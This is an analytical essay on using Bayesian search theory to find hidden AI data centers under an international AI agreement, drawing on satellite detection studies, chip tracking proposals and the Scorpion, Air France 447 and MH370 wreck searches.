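The claim that satellites are reliable above 10 MW comes from a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the test sample and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the two smallest was a university computing cluster.

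The sample therefore contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the 100% success rate is based on, and the result is much stronger evidence if there were many than if there were few. They also note that it does not establish the smallest size anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, and more effort might reveal smaller sites.

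A success rate of 100% also doesn't measure false alarms, since a program that labeled every building a data center would achieve it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic about finding unknown sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, studied two large data centers whose locations were public. One was a 100 MW project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The other was xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, where the author identified the cooling equipment, substations and generators. Counting the cooling units gave a power estimate of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

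These case studies show that images are good for monitoring a large site once analysts know where it is. The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch. Even sites above 50 to 100 MW may have buildings too generic to recognize. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and some Amazon data centers may show no clear cooling signature. Any method that relies on cooling equipment could therefore miss a data center even when its owner isn't trying to hide it.

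The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A classifier can do very well when given a picture of a data center, but searching a whole country also requires recent pictures of every possible location and a way to check thousands of suspicious buildings. The study describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, partly because data centers are hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings. Since d concerns the country-wide task, the classifier's 100% is best treated as an upper limit.

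The chance of finding a facility also depends on when the search takes place. Construction changes a large area of ground over many months, whereas a finished data center may show little activity except parked cars. But early construction can be ambiguous. In May 2024, five months before the Ajman announcement, the images showed only storage units and two fenced yards. An analyst who did not know about the project would have had little reason to suspect a data center.

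Epoch AI's public catalog, which includes sites holding about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, shows what a search of open sources can reveal. In its entry for *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, Epoch combines satellite images, regulatory filings and data on chips to estimate that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment. Epoch marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative, since pictures of a building do not show whose programs are running inside.

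Epoch AI deliberately looked for large, visible facilities, so 15% should not be used as a detection probability. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or database. Epoch AI also says that many data centers below 100 MW could together contain a significant amount of AI compute. A 100 MW site is ten times the size at which the classifier began to succeed, so the absence of a 20 MW site from the catalog would be very weak evidence that none exists.

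More efficient chips will also make a given amount of computing capacity harder to find. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents but only 395 MW of electrical power for computing. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 4.4 MW instead of 10, a range in which nobody has shown that the classifier works.

### Estimating d from a series of trials

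Suppose searchers try to find 20 test sites and find all of them. It is tempting to conclude that d is 100%. But a method that misses 14% of sites would still find all 20 about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss probability is below about 14%. After n trials without a miss, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or approximately 3/n when n is large. The last column of the table shows what a failed search would do to a prior of 20% if the miss probability were at its upper limit.

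| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the miss probability | Posterior from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 14% | 3.4% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

A single miss in 20 trials raises the limit from 14% to about 22%.

Very high detection probabilities are therefore difficult to demonstrate. Lowering a prior of 20% to 0.1% requires a d of about 99.6%, and searchers would need about 750 trials without a miss to show that a method had reached it. There may not be that many data centers above 10 MW in the world. Test sites also provide less evidence when they are similar to each other. If one company built all 20 test sites to the same design, finding them mainly shows that the method works on that design.

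The same reasoning applies to failures. The classifier missed all four sites below 10 MW, but a method that finds half of such sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. With 95% confidence, the result shows only that d is below 53% for sites like those, not that small sites are undetectable.

The upper limit is a cautious figure. For a best estimate, an analyst should use the average miss probability in the updating rule instead. Laplace's rule, which the previous section applied to treaty violations, gives an average of (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 4.5%, after 20 successes and no misses. A failed search then lowers a prior of 20% to 1.1%, compared with 3.4% at the upper limit. An analyst could reasonably report both results. The average is suitable only for a single search, because whatever caused one miss may cause the next.

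Analysts also need a separate estimate for each range of facility sizes. Suppose searchers in a test find all 95 large sites but miss all 5 small ones. Their overall success rate is 95%, but applying that rate to a small hidden facility would greatly overstate the chance of finding it.

When trials aren't possible, researchers can sometimes estimate the detection probability from a second list of data centers. Suppose electricity records reveal 50 large data centers in a region, and analysts using satellite images had already found 40 of them. The satellite search then has a detection probability of about 80% for such sites. This works only if the two lists are independent. In practice, both lists are likely to include the conspicuous sites and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too high.

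### Testing with concealed sites

Tests on known data centers overstate d for a hidden one, most obviously because their owners did not try to hide them. Many owners published permits, held press events and put large cooling towers outside. A state breaking a treaty would presumably avoid all of this if it could.

Known sites are also unrepresentative even of data centers that nobody tried to hide. Researchers can test a method only on sites that someone has already found or the owner has announced, so the test leaves out the obscure sites that a search is most likely to miss. A method can therefore find 100% of the test sites and still miss many ordinary data centers.

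A blind exercise would avoid much of this bias. One team would set up or choose test sites of various sizes and try to conceal them. A second team would search without knowing how many sites there were, and some regions would have none. The searchers would submit their findings before learning the answers. This would test the whole process, including image collection, follow-up visits and the analysts' judgment.

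Beginning in 1978, Coast Guard researchers ran similar tests at sea. They anchored small boats and life rafts at known positions, sent out crews to look for them, and recorded which ones each crew passed without noticing. This let them measure lateral range curves directly. No one had tried to hide the boats and rafts, so a data center exercise would also need a team whose job was to defeat the search.

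Building test sites would also be expensive. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices, so nobody is likely to build dozens of sites with real chips. Equipment that drew the same power and gave off the same heat could be used to test searches that rely on satellites and electricity records, but not those that rely on informants or chip records. A government could also use some of its own data centers, if the searchers didn't know where they were. The Institute for Progress recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation, and such exercises would show how well those methods worked.

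The results would still depend on how skilled the hiding team was. A hostile government might have more money and time, in which case the exercise would overstate d. But a hiding team that knew exactly how the searchers worked might hide a facility better than any foreign government could, and the exercise would then understate d.

Even so, the exercise could change the conclusion a great deal. Suppose searchers find all 20 ordinary test sites but only 12 of 20 concealed ones. By Laplace's rule, the average miss probability is 4.5% for ordinary sites and 41% for concealed ones. After a failed search, an analyst with a 20% prior would put the probability of a hidden facility at about 9% using the concealed-site results, instead of 1% using the ordinary ones.

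## Dividing search effort among places and methods

The detection probability d depends on where searchers look and how good their sensors are. No inspectorate can search everywhere thoroughly, so it has to divide limited resources among regions and methods. Search theory gives a rule for doing this.

### The allocation problem

Suppose that a hidden facility, if one exists, is in region i of a country with probability pᵢ, and that searchers spend an amount of effort zᵢ there. Under the random-search formula, they find a facility in that region with probability 1 − exp(−αᵢzᵢ), where αᵢ is the search efficiency, or how much coverage each unit of effort buys. Over the whole country,

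d = Σ pᵢ(1 − exp(−αᵢzᵢ))

The searchers want to make d as large as possible for a fixed total effort.

A little more effort in region i raises d at the rate pᵢαᵢ exp(−αᵢzᵢ), called the marginal return. It falls as effort accumulates, because the searchers increasingly go over ground they have already covered. If they are working in two regions and the marginal return is higher in one, they can raise d by moving some effort there from the other. They can keep gaining in this way until the two returns are equal. Under the best plan, then, the marginal return has the same value, λ, in every region that gets any effort. A region gets none if even its first hour of searching would return no more than λ. Solving for the effort gives

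zᵢ = (1/αᵢ) ln(pᵢαᵢ/λ) if pᵢαᵢ is greater than λ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

where λ takes whatever value makes the efforts add up to the total.

In an invented example, regions A, B and C hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the probability, α is 1 everywhere, and the searchers have two units of effort. The best split is about 1.35 units in A, 0.65 in B and none in C. The marginal returns are 0.6 exp(−z) in A and 0.3 exp(−z) in B, where z is the effort in that region, so they are equal when A gets ln 2, or about 0.69, more units than B. Both are then 0.156, which is higher than the 0.1 return from starting work in C.

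| Plan | Effort in A | Effort in B | Effort in C | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 59% |
| In proportion to probability | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 57% |
| Everything in A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52% |
| Even split | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 49% |

If the prior probability of a hidden facility is 20%, finding nothing lowers it to 9.3% under the best split of search effort and 11.4% under an even split. The proportional split does almost as well as the best one, so searchers lose little by dividing their effort approximately, if their probability estimates are about right.

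### Choosing the next place to look

Site visits come one at a time, and some cost more than others. The statistician David Blackwell solved this version of the problem by 1964. In his solution, searchers multiply the current probability that the facility is at each place by the chance that one more visit would find it if it is there, then divide by the cost of the visit. They go next to the place with the highest result.

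Suppose that A, B and C again hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the probability. A look at A takes three weeks and has a 60% chance of finding a facility that is there. A look at B or C takes one week and has a 50% chance. The first look at A therefore has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of success, or 12% per week, compared with 15% per week for B and 5% for C. The searchers should start with B, even though the facility is twice as likely to be in A. A second look at B adds only 7.5% per week, so A comes next, followed by B again, C, and A again.

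*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) explains why the rule works, using a graphical proof that W. L. Black published in 1965. The same idea can be shown by swapping two neighboring looks in a schedule, one with success probability *a* and cost *s*, the other with success probability *b* and cost *t*. Doing the look that costs *s* first delays the other's possible success by *s*, for an expected loss of *bs*. The opposite order has an expected loss of *at*. The look with the higher ratio of success probability to cost should therefore go first, and any schedule that breaks this rule has a neighboring pair that could be swapped to lower the expected cost. Each repeated look at the same place is worth less than the one before, so the ranking never puts a second look before the first.

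Blackwell's rule minimizes the average cost of finding the facility. Kadane showed in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search* (1967) that the same ranking also gives the best chance of finding it on a fixed budget. The searchers carry out only the looks whose ratio is above a cut-off. The proof adapts the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to design the most sensitive test for a given rate of false alarms.

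A complication arises when the budget runs out partway through a look. With three weeks in the example, searchers who began with B would not have time for A. They could look at B twice and C once, for a 27.5% chance of success, but spending all three weeks on A would give them a 36% chance. Kadane's result avoids this problem by allowing a partial last look. The problem matters little when each look is a small part of the budget.

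Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) covers effort that searchers can divide as finely as they like. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) restates the main result. If each extra unit of effort in a place brings a smaller gain than the last, always adding effort where the marginal return is highest produces a "uniformly optimal" plan, one that gives the highest possible detection probability at every moment of the search. In the three-region example, the plan puts the first 0.69 units into A, splits the next 2.2 evenly between A and B, and gives C a share only after that. The plan is therefore optimal even if the search leader doesn't know when the money will run out.

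The condition that gains shrink as spending grows can fail. A network of ground sensors might detect nothing until most of it is in place, so the first million dollars spent on it would gain nothing and the last million would gain a lot. A planner has to judge such a project as a whole rather than one million dollars at a time.

### Methods as well as places

The same reasoning applies to a choice of methods. *Optimal discrete search with technological choice* (Kadane, 2015) gives each pairing of a location and a technology its own cost and chance of overlooking the object. A planner can then compare a satellite pass over one province with an audit of company records in another.

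Suppose a hidden facility has a 40% chance of being large and a 60% chance of being small. A satellite survey costs $5 million and finds 80% of large facilities but only 10% of small ones. An audit of chip records costs $10 million and leads inspectors to half of all facilities, whatever their size. The survey should come first because it has a 38% chance of finding the facility, or 7.6 percentage points per million dollars, compared with 5 for the audit.

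If the survey finds nothing, any facility is probably small. A second survey would add about 12 points to the detection probability, or 2.4 points per million dollars, while the audit would add 31 points, or 3.1 per million. With $15 million, one survey and one audit would give a detection probability of 69%, compared with 56% for three surveys. The 56% is probably too high, because it assumes that each survey has an independent chance of finding the sites the others missed, and real surveys would tend to miss the same sites.

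The ranking is not always as simple as it is in this calculation. In *Fast or Slow*, Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2020) studied searchers who can examine each location either quickly or carefully. They found conditions under which one mode is always right for a location. When none of these conditions holds, the best choice depends on all the other locations and is extremely complicated to work out. However, simple approximate rules came close to the best result in their numerical tests.

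Planners may also care more about some facilities than others. In *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, Hauser and McCarthy (2009) note that surveys for invasive species usually go where the species is most likely to be. They also consider the benefit of finding it and how easy it is to find. In a search for data centers, multiplying each pᵢ by the harm the facility could do would shift effort toward larger sites.

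### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

The most important choice of method is between following AI chips from the factory and looking for the buildings that house them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a determined state.

A state could split a large training run among many sites. Twenty data centers with 5,000 chips each would match one with 100,000, and Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept a 30% higher cost to stay hidden. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Nobody has published a test of the satellite classifier on sites of that size.

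They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized data center would find no AI chips in most of them. They would also have to ask to enter buildings that run governments' classified networks. AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, which are much easier to watch than every large building in a country.

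Splitting 100,000 chips among twenty small sites helps a state hide them less than it seems to, because searchers get twenty chances to find a site. Suppose a search would find a single site holding all the chips 80% of the time. If the chances of finding each small site are independent, splitting lowers the chance of any discovery only if each site has less than a 7.7% chance of being found. At 2% each, searchers have a 33% chance of finding at least one, and a single discovery could expose the whole program. However, sites built to the same design could all escape detection for the same reason, which would favor the state.

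Koopmanschap and Barten ask which measures still work as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Their analysis supports Scher and Thiergart on new chips. Inspectors can follow each chip from fabrication to installation whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100, although stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as that number falls. In the worst case, governments could halt chip production. Secret chip factories might become feasible if simpler chips were enough for a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such factories to be easier to find than the data centers they would supply.

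Tracking new chips doesn't help inspectors find a facility full of chips bought before the agreement, so its marginal return against such a facility is zero, however much they spend on it. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not match to a specific company, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 200 sites with 5,000 chips each.

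Governments could reduce that number without searching for buildings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and let international inspectors check samples. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work also describes a low-tech option, in which inspectors count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras. Servers in known places can also help verify a chip's location by sending it signals, since the delay before it replies limits how far away it can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

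Querying chips to check their locations is very cheap, but it works best when the chips' owners cooperate. If a chip stops responding, searchers know it is missing but not where it went. Scher and Thiergart also warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its location.

The case for tracking is therefore strong for new chips and much weaker for old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if tracking works, the search for hidden facilities is needed only when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach those facilities afterwards. A sensible plan would fund tracking from the start and search for buildings mainly in the early years, focusing on sites that could hold the missing chips. The search would have to resume if tracking failed.

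### Spending everything where looking is easy

Searchers can get a poor result if they search only where it is easy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a facility has a 30% chance of being in open country, where α is 2, and a 70% chance of being in industrial cities, where α is 0.5. The first hours are best spent in the open country, because 0.3 × 2 is greater than 0.7 × 0.5. But returns there fall quickly, and the best division of two units of effort puts only 0.62 in the open country and 1.38 in the cities. That gives a detection probability of 56%. Spending both units in the open country gives 29%, and more effort there could not raise it above 30%.

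More satellite monitoring of large, known sites, like the two in the Federation of American Scientists study, would do little to reveal a 5 MW site in an industrial park. It is still a tempting use of search effort, because satellites produce impressive coverage figures.

Searchers can also overlook a place because they think of it as already checked. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the designs of declared data centers, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

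### Finding a facility and supporting a claim of absence

The search plan most likely to find a facility may be a poor way to convince others that none exists. In the three-region example, the best split has a 74% chance of finding a facility in A if one is there, 48% in B and zero in C. If the prior probability that a facility exists is 20%, a failed search lowers the probability of one in A from 12% to 3.5% but raises the probability of one in C from 2% to 2.3%.

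This is no problem for searchers who trust their own estimates and care only about the country as a whole, because the plan with the highest d also leaves them with the least doubt. But suppose a rival government puts the probabilities for A, B and C at 10%, 30% and 60%. On those estimates, the same search had a d of only 22%. An even split would have had a d of 49% on anyone's estimates, because it gives the same chance of detection in every region. If some regions are harder to search, the searchers would have to put more effort into them to equalize the chances.

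Even coverage lowers d from 59% to 49% by the searchers' own estimates. They might accept this drop if the search is meant to reassure a rival, or if they fear that a state would learn their plan and move its facility to C.

Hong makes a related distinction between the subjective detection probability, which averages over the places where the searchers think the object might be, and the true one, which depends on where it actually is. The uniformly optimal plan maximizes the subjective probability, but another plan can have a higher true probability. No method can maximize the true probability, since that would require putting all the effort in the right place from the start. Hong proves that the true probability under the optimal plan approaches 100% as effort grows without limit. The proof assumes that the searchers gave the true location some probability and that enough effort there would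 reveal the object. A facility hidden from every available sensor would violate the second assumption.

The best plan changes again if analysts know that a facility exists and must say where it is. Kadane's 2015 paper treats this as a separate problem from finding the object. In the three-region example, the analysts should search only B and C, with about 1.55 and 0.45 units of effort, and name A if they find nothing. They would name the right region 87% of the time, compared with 74% if they used the best plan for finding the facility and then guessed. But they would never search A, the most likely location, and would find the facility itself only 27% of the time.

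## Updating after a search fails: the Scorpion, Air France 447 and MH370

Searchers at sea plan each search with a probability map, which divides the search area into cells and gives the chance that the object is in each one. After a failed search, they update every cell according to how likely the search was to miss the object if it was there. This shifts probability from the cells they searched thoroughly to the cells they did not search.

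Analysts used maps like this to look for the submarine USS Scorpion, Air France Flight 447 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 (MH370). Searchers found the first two and were still looking for the third in early December 2026.

### USS Scorpion

The American nuclear submarine Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Underwater listening systems recorded an explosion followed by crushing sounds. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy combined these recordings with the submarine's presumed track and speed to choose a search area about 400 miles southwest of the Azores.

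Within that area, the likely position of the wreck depended on what had gone wrong. Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpions*, explain that the analysts used nine scenarios for the loss, weighted by credibility, and combined them by a Monte Carlo method. In such a calculation, a computer picks a scenario at random, choosing the more credible ones more often. It then draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as the submarine's speed and heading, and records the cell where the wreck would lie. After thousands of runs, the share that end in a cell is that cell's probability.

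The result is a weighted average. For example, if scenarios with a total weight of 70% give a cell a 10% chance and the rest give it a 2% chance, the cell's probability is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, or 7.6%.

Searchers found the Scorpion within 260 yards of the highest-probability cell on the original map. This was impressive for a map based on subjective weights, but it probably also involved some luck, since even the best cell on such a map usually holds only a small part of the total probability.

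During the search, analysts kept recalculating, for each cell, the chance that the effort so far would have detected the wreck if it were there. They averaged these chances, weighted by the probabilities on the original map, to get a "search effectiveness probability". This is the same quantity as the detection probability d for a whole country. Richardson and Stone used it as their main measure of progress, and inspectors looking for data centers could use d the same way.

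### Air France 447

Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. After two years of failed searches, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, asked a team of analysts for a new map. Stone, Keller and colleagues describe how they made it in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

The aircraft had transmitted its position about four minutes before its messages stopped, so the BEA concluded that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of that point. Inside this circle, the analysts' prior combined three maps:

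- a uniform map, with a weight of 35%
- a map that peaked at the last known position, based on nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude, also with a weight of 35%
- a map made by calculating where winds and currents had carried the recovered bodies from, with a weight of 30% because the currents were so uncertain

Stone and colleagues later decided that they should have averaged only the first two maps, then multiplied the result by the likelihood of the drift evidence at each point. Averaging is suitable for combining rival accounts of what happened, but the drift of the bodies was evidence about the crash site whatever had caused the crash.

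The team then updated the prior for four failed searches, using a separate estimate of how good each had been.

| Failed search | Assumed chance of detection in the area covered |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for floating debris, June 2009 | At most 30% |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June and July 2009 | 77% |
| Sonar search of the seabed, August 2009 | 90% |
| Sonar search of the seabed, April and May 2010 | 90% |

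The first figure is low because searchers took almost six days to find any debris. This delay was so unlikely under the usual detection tables that the team assumed a 70% chance that something unknown had made the search useless.

The 2010 search began in a rectangle that oceanographers had calculated from the drift of bodies and debris. The rectangle supposedly had a 95% chance of containing the wreck, but the wreck was not there. Stone and colleagues argue that not using Bayesian methods that year delayed the discovery by up to a year. A response, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the same drift data would have led to a different rectangle. It might not have. Stone's team also used drift data, but gave it a weight of only 30%.

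### The silent beacons

The search for the beacons had the largest effect on the map. Each of the two flight recorders had a beacon that should have started emitting sound when it touched water. The team gave the ships' sensors a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 meters, and each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they survived or failed together, it was 72%. The team gave the second case a 75% weight, so its overall estimate of the chance of hearing a beacon was 77%.

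This estimate included about a 16% chance that both beacons had failed. But the team's paper describes multiplying a location's probability by 0.23 for every ship's track that passed within range. Two passes would therefore reduce it to about 5% of its original value, which is too low because a dead beacon is silent on every pass. Under the team's assumptions about beacon survival, the chance of hearing nothing in two passes within range of the wreck was about 17%.

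In the illustration below, the area within range of the ships initially has a 60% chance of containing the wreck.

| How analysts treat the silence | Chance of silence if the wreck is there | Probability that the wreck is there |
|---|---|---|
| The search was certain to hear a beacon | 0% | 0% |
| Two passes, treated as independent | 5% | 7% |
| Two passes, allowing for dead beacons | 17% | 20% |
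| One pass | 23% | 26% |
| Both beacons were dead | 100% | 60% |

Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons enough to make a second map that assumed both had failed. They later wrote that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together. That calculation would also have shown how strongly the silence suggested that both beacons had failed. If the wreck was within range of a single pass, hearing nothing raised the probability of this from 16% to about 70%.

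The BEA began the 2011 search near the center of the circle and found the wreck within a week, about 4 kilometers down. The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly when they listened for the beacons, and that had a high probability on the second map. A recovered beacon made no sound when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery.

As the *Discussion* notes, the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out every area that earlier searches had covered. This is good evidence for giving failed searches less than full weight. It is weaker evidence that the team's probabilities were accurate, because the team made two maps, and the better one depended on a doubt that the other had given too little weight.

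### MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on March 8, 2014, with 239 people aboard. It exchanged automatic signals with a satellite for hours after it vanished from radar. The timing of the last exchange showed how far the aircraft was from the satellite, which placed it somewhere along a curve through the Indian Ocean called the seventh arc. Investigators used other features of the signals and models of the aircraft's flight to estimate where on the arc it had most likely been.

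The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led a sonar search of 120,000 square kilometers of seabed that ended in January 2017. Its report, *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), put the chance of detecting the debris at over 95% where the sonar images were good, an average of 70% where rocks or rough terrain might hide it, and zero where the images had gaps. Gaps made up about 2% of the area after the first pass with towed sonar, and difficult terrain about another 2%. These figures imply an average chance of detection of roughly 93% before underwater vehicles filled many of the gaps.

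The ratings involved judgment, but the ATSB had tested its equipment. Each sonar system had to detect targets on a test range before crews used it in the search. Crews also towed sonar over a shipwreck at four heights to check that they could detect a field of low-lying debris. During the search, they marked 661 objects on the seabed, investigated 82 of them, and found four shipwrecks but no aircraft.

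The most likely area moved as investigators improved their models and obtained new evidence:

| Date | Main basis for the map | Priority area along the arc |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Two methods of reconstructing the flight path | 33.5°S to 38.3°S |
| December 2015 | A Bayesian model that allowed for several turns | 36.1°S to 39.5°S |
| November 2016 | The failed search, the drift of debris and new evidence about the end of the flight | About 33°S to 36°S |

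The failed search also changed which flight paths seemed plausible. According to the ATSB's *MH370* (2016), a report on an expert review, analysts initially treated five autopilot modes as equally likely. The satellite data favored two of them, which mostly led to the southern part of the search area. When searchers found nothing there, the other three modes, which led farther north, became more likely.

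An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two groups of flight paths are equally likely, and a search covers 95% of the first group's endpoints but only 50% of the second's. If the search has a 95% chance of detecting wreckage in the area it covers, its failure raises the probability of the second group from 50% to 84%.

By the time of the review, searchers had covered more than 85% of the highest-probability flight paths with over 95% confidence. The experts recommended searching a further 25,000 square kilometers and concluded that this would exhaust the prospective areas. They removed the areas already searched from their new map, which amounts to treating a 95% chance of detection as 100%. If the searched area originally held 85% of the probability and the chance of detection was 95%, that area would still have held 22% of the probability after the search failed.

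Keeping that 22% would not have changed the next step. If the other 78% was all in the recommended zone, each square kilometer there was about 17 times as likely to contain the wreck as one in the old area. But the 22% would matter a lot if the next search also failed.

### When the map leaves something out

In 2018, the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched more than 112,000 square kilometers, according to *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (Gartland, 2026). The company searched immediately north of the old area and again found nothing.

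Suppose that Ocean Infinity had a 95% chance of detecting the wreck if it was in the zone the experts recommended. On a map that contained only that zone and the ATSB's area, a second failure would send most of the probability back to where the ATSB had already looked. The outcome is different if the mapmaker initially sets aside 5% for the possibility that a basic assumption is wrong and the wreck is somewhere else:

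| Location of the wreck | Before either search | After the first failure | After the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSB's area | 81% | 17% | 41% |
| Recommended zone | 14% | 61% | 7% |
| Anywhere else | 5% | 21% | 51% |

These numbers are illustrative, but any map has the same problem. Its probabilities must add up to 100%, so leaving out a possibility gives it a probability of zero, which no number of failed searches can raise.

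Ocean Infinity searched again in March 2025 and from the end of that year until January 2026. AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) reports that the company found nothing. In June 2026, Malaysia extended the company's contract by a year so it could search the remaining 7,428.54 square kilometers of the agreed area. The company resumed searching on December 6 and will continue intermittently for 60 days, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia resumes search for missing MH370 airliner* (2026). It will receive $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise.

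Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the transport ministry considers this area the most likely to contain the aircraft. The area could be more likely than any other and still have a low probability of containing it.

Independent investigators have proposed other sites, including one near 29°S. Gartland notes that some of them doubt the satellite data altogether. A drift study for the ATSB counted against latitudes from 25°S to 32°S, partly because aircraft and ships had found no floating debris in the weeks after the crash. The strength of that argument depends on how likely searchers were to spot any debris there. Some caution is warranted, because the Air France searchers missed floating debris for almost six days.

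### Elsewhere or nowhere

The Scorpion and both aircraft certainly existed, so when a search of one place failed, the probability of finding them elsewhere had to rise. A hidden data center may not exist, so its probability map must also include the possibility that there is none. A failed search raises that probability as well as the probability that the data center is somewhere nobody has searched.

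In the invented example below, searchers examine regions A and B but not C. The table compares a lost aircraft with a hidden data center whose prior probability of existing is either 20% or 90%. The relative probabilities of the three regions start out the same in all three cases.

| Possibility | Detection probability | Lost aircraft | Data center, 20% prior | Data center, 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
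| In region A | 90% | 50% → 12.5% | 10% → 1.1% | 45% → 9.8% |
| In region B | 50% | 30% → 37.5% | 6% → 3.4% | 27% → 29.3% |
| In region C | 0% | 20% → 50% | 4% → 4.5% | 18% → 39.1% |
| Does not exist | – | 0% → 0% | 80% → 90.9% | 10% → 21.7% |

With a 20% prior, the total probability of a hidden facility falls to 9.1%, and about half of what remains is in C.

The probabilities of "region C" and "does not exist" grow by the same factor, because the search would have found nothing in either case, so their ratio stays at 1 to 20. In general, if the prior probability is *u* for a facility in the unsearched region and *n* for no facility, the odds between the two are *u* to *n* both before and after the search. Searching A and B more thoroughly cannot change those odds, so even a perfect search of both would leave a 4/84, or 4.8%, chance of a facility in C.

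A government with a 90% prior still puts the probability of a facility at 78% after the search, and now considers C the most likely location. Searching C is the best way to bring its estimate closer to that of a government with a 20% prior.

C could also be a type of building that inspectors did not visit, or a concealment method that none of their sensors can detect. As with the MH370 map, analysts should reserve some probability for possibilities they have not thought of.

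The possibility that there is nothing to find also makes it harder to notice a bad search. Suppose a sensor has a 10% chance of not working at all and otherwise has a 95% chance of detecting the object anywhere in the search area. For a wreck that is certainly in the area, finding nothing raises the chance that the sensor is broken from 10% to 69%. For a data center with a 20% prior probability of existing, finding nothing raises that chance only to 12%, because the most likely explanation is that no data center exists.

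The Air France searchers knew that the wreck was somewhere, so repeated failure gave them a strong reason to doubt that the beacons were working. Inspectors who find no data center have much less reason to doubt their methods, even when the methods are equally bad, because there may be no data center to find. They therefore need to test their sensors on known targets, as the ATSB did.

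## Adding up repeated clean inspections

An agreement on AI would last for years, and inspectors would search the same country many times. A clean inspection is one site visit or search pass in which inspectors find no violation. A series of clean inspections should lower the probability of a hidden facility more if each one could have caught what the earlier ones missed.

The calculations below assume that the facility, if there is one, existed throughout the series. Projects that begin between inspections need a different method.

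### Independent inspections

Inspections are independent if missing a facility once does not make the inspectors any more likely to miss it the next time. Each clean result then multiplies the odds by the same factor, 1 − d, so after n of them

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)^n

With a prior of 20% and a d of 50%, the first clean inspection lowers the probability of a hidden facility from 20% to 11%, and the fifth lowers it from 1.5% to 0.8%. Both inspections halve the odds, so they are equally informative. The fifth lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, compared with nine for the first, because the probability was already low. An official who looks only at percentage points could therefore undervalue the later inspections.

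Treating inspections as independent is reasonable when inspectors miss things because of chance events that change from one inspection to the next, such as cloud cover, a tired analyst or the random choice of which buildings to visit.

### Shared blind spots

Other causes of failure stay the same from one search to the next. If a facility is underground and the searchers rely on pictures of roofs, they will miss it every time. This is a shared blind spot, something that keeps a target hidden however many times the search is repeated. The search for Air France 447 had one because the plane's beacons were dead, so ships listening for them could pass over the wreck any number of times and hear nothing.

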